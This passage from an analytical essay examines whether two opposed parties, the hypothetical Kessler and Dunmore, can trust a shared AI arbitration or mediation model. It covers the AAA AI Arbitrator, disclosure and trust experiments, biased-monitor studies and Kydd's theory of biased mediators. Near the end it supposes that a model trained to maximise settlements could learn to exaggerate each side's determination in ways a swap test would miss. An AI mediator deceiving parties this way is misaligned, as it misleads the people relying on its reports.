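Parties to some construction disputes can already use a shared model, the AI Arbitrator, which the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched in November 2025. According to the association's description, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026), the parties agree to have their dispute decided on documents alone. The AI organises the documents, analyses the claims and evidence, and drafts an award.

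Before the decision stage, the parties may review and comment on the AI's summaries of their claims and submissions. A human arbitrator then reviews the analysis, makes any changes, signs and issues the award, and is responsible for the final decision.

Reviewing the summaries would help Kessler if the AI had overlooked the telephone call. It would not expose a very strict reading of notice clauses, because the draft award could give the call no weight even if the summary described it correctly. The Association's description does not mention letting the parties comment on the draft award or examine the model.

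The human arbitrator could correct an unfair draft, but the protection this gives depends on how often arbitrators do so. Suppose the AI wrongly rules against the builder in 40 of 200 test cases, and arbitrators correct half of those drafts. Builders would still lose 20 cases they should have won. If the Association published how often arbitrators change drafts, and in whose favour, the parties could judge the risk better. But a low rate of changes could mean either that the drafts were good or that arbitrators were approving them too readily. The Association could find out which by giving arbitrators some test drafts with known errors.

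The American Arbitration Association's *AI Governance at the AAA* lists principles for its AI systems, including support for fair and unbiased outcomes, understandable outputs and continued monitoring. The two documents give parties some reason to trust the institution and the human arbitrator, but neither reports the results of a swap test, separate error rates for claimants and respondents, or any other test for bias in the model.

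The Association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision. If the simulator used the same model, Kessler could try a rough swap test on it. But the Association presents it as a separate tool, so a result from one might not apply to the other.

### Experiments on disclosure

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied how students in an online course reacted to grades from an algorithm that used their classmates' assessments. The experiment compared three levels of information about how the grading worked. WARC, a marketing publication, reports that 103 students took part.

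Kizilcec reports that students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation. But too much information reduced their trust again. The amount of information did not affect trust among students whose grades met their expectations.

This suggests that an explanation would matter more to Kessler, who expected a larger award, than to a satisfied Dunmore, and that a dishonest service would gain most by explaining itself to the losing party. The study had only about 34 students per level of information, and fewer once divided by whether the grade disappointed them, so it cannot show exactly how much information is best.

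A wider collection of findings suggests that the effect of transparency looks stronger in less rigorous research. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gathered claims about transparency and trust from published studies:

| Type of evidence | Trust increased | No effect | Trust decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation (103 claims) | 94 | 2 | 7 |
| Controlled experiments (14 claims) | 8 | 6 | 0 |

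Of the claims based on uncontrolled observation, 91% reported an increase, compared with 57% of those based on controlled experiments. This comparison is only suggestive, because some claims came from the same paper and a count of claims does not measure the size of an effect.

In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), which *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* summarises, people did trust somebody less after that person disclosed using AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of perceived legitimacy. If the same happens in arbitration, an arbitrator who admits that AI drafted an award could be trusted less than one who conceals it.

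Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested 40 people who read news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered their trust. Both disclosures made readers check the sources more often, especially the detailed one, which about two-thirds of the readers still preferred. The loss of trust may not have been harmful, since it is sensible to check the sources after learning that AI helped write an article. In interviews, though, readers said their interest in the topic influenced their checking more than trust did.

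AI disclaimers sometimes have little visible effect on trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice paragraphs that carried different disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. High average trust does not by itself show that people were overconfident, because trust in good advice is justified.

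People can also rely on a system more when it is less accurate. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which people explored data with an AI guide under four levels of transparency. Transparency did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the guide, but they used more of its suggestions in the harder task, where the suggestions were less accurate. Misleading explanations can raise trust without good reason, as they did among the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study.

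### Experiments with opponents

Most of these participants used a system alone, with no opponent who might have tuned it. Oestman and Wilson (2023), in *The Effect of Biased Peacekeepers on Building Trust*, came closer to a dispute by creating hostility between two groups. The 144 participants competed for a prize and could pay to destroy the other group's lottery tickets. On average, they destroyed 28% to 52% of the tickets in each round.

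The participants then played a trust game. One player sent money to a member of the other group, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. There was a 50% chance that some of the returned money would be lost by accident, so a second player who returned little could blame bad luck.

In one version, a computerised monitor always reported truthfully whether an accident had happened. In another, half its reports were false and protected the second player. A third version had no monitor. Participants knew which rules applied, so the honest monitor was like a shared system that both sides had fully verified.

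First players sent somewhat more money with the honest monitor than with the biased one, but the difference in averages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). A test of the whole distribution found a difference (p = 0.02). Second players also returned somewhat more with the honest monitor, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). They returned significantly more with the biased monitor than with none. Oestman and Wilson call their results weak and suggest that stronger hostility and longer experience might produce larger effects. Kessler and Dunmore take the experiment as a warning that even perfect verification may do little to make opponents trust each other.

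In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people to play a seller in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey. A language model played the buyer. Some disputes had no mediator, and in the others the mediator was either another language model or an inexperienced human. The AI mediators reduced negative emotions more than the human ones did. The evidence that they also helped the parties find better deals was weaker.

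The dispute was invented and only the seller was human, so the experiment could not test whether two opposed people would trust the same AI. A biased mediator might also calm the parties just as well, so calming them does not show that a mediator deserves their trust.

### Can a known lean make a model more credible?

Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that a mediator who favours one side can be more credible than a neutral one when warning that side that its opponent will fight. This runs against the common assumption that mediators should be neutral.

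Suppose a human mediator is helping Kessler and Dunmore settle. Dunmore can offer $60,000 or $100,000. Kessler would certainly accept $100,000, because a court would award that amount. A lawsuit would cost Dunmore $30,000 on top of the award. The chance that Kessler would accept $60,000 is 80% if the mediator's private information suggests that Kessler is reluctant to sue, but only 20% if it suggests that Kessler is determined to sue.

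A mediator who cares only about preventing a lawsuit will always say that Kessler is determined, because the larger offer removes all risk. Dunmore knows this and has no reason to believe the warning, even when it is true.

Now suppose the mediator values each dollar that Dunmore saves at b dollars, and regards a lawsuit as a loss of $16,000. If Kessler seems reluctant to sue, the mediator does better by saying so when

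0.8 × b × $40,000 > 0.2 × $16,000, or b > 0.1

If Kessler seems determined, the mediator does better by saying so when

0.2 × b × $40,000 < 0.8 × $16,000, or b < 1.6

Between these limits, the mediator has a reason to be honest in both situations, so Dunmore can believe the warning. A mediator who favored Dunmore more strongly would recommend the smaller offer even when it was likely to cause a lawsuit.

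Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathised with Britain, and the Argentine leader did not believe the warning, although it was true. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin visited Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, while Russian officials were warning of a NATO ground attack. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms, and Kydd argues that Russia's sympathy for Serbia made the warning credible. However, Kydd acknowledges a competing account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion was unimportant.

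Other research limits this argument. Menninga (2023), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, found that balanced mediation efforts made agreement more likely in civil wars between 1989 and 2005. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that mediators can also be credible because they would suffer if someone exposed a deception. As Oestman and Wilson explain, Kydd himself later concluded that a third party should be unbiased when its job is to monitor whether each side keeps an agreement.

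Kydd's argument only partly applies to a model. A neutral human mediator is hard to believe because nobody can stop them from lying to keep the peace. If the parties have verified a model's weights and prompt, they can test whether it honestly reports that an opponent is weak. Verification could then make the model credible, as bias makes a mediator credible in Kydd's argument. But a developer might have trained the model to produce as many settlements as possible, which could teach it to exaggerate how determined each side is. A swap test would miss this if the model exaggerated equally for both sides.

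An arbitration model decides the case instead of advising on an opponent's determination, so the argument about warnings doesn't apply to its awards. A known lean can still make some awards more credible. Kydd mentions an older theory in which advice is especially informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias. Take the earlier model that wrongly rules against deserving builders 20% of the time and against deserving owners 5% of the time. If each side deserves to win half the cases, the chance that a ruling for the builder is correct is

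0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 94%

and the chance that a ruling for the owner is correct is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

Dunmore would therefore have more reason than Kessler to accept a defeat. But Kessler could reasonably refuse to use a model that errs against builders four times as often as against owners.
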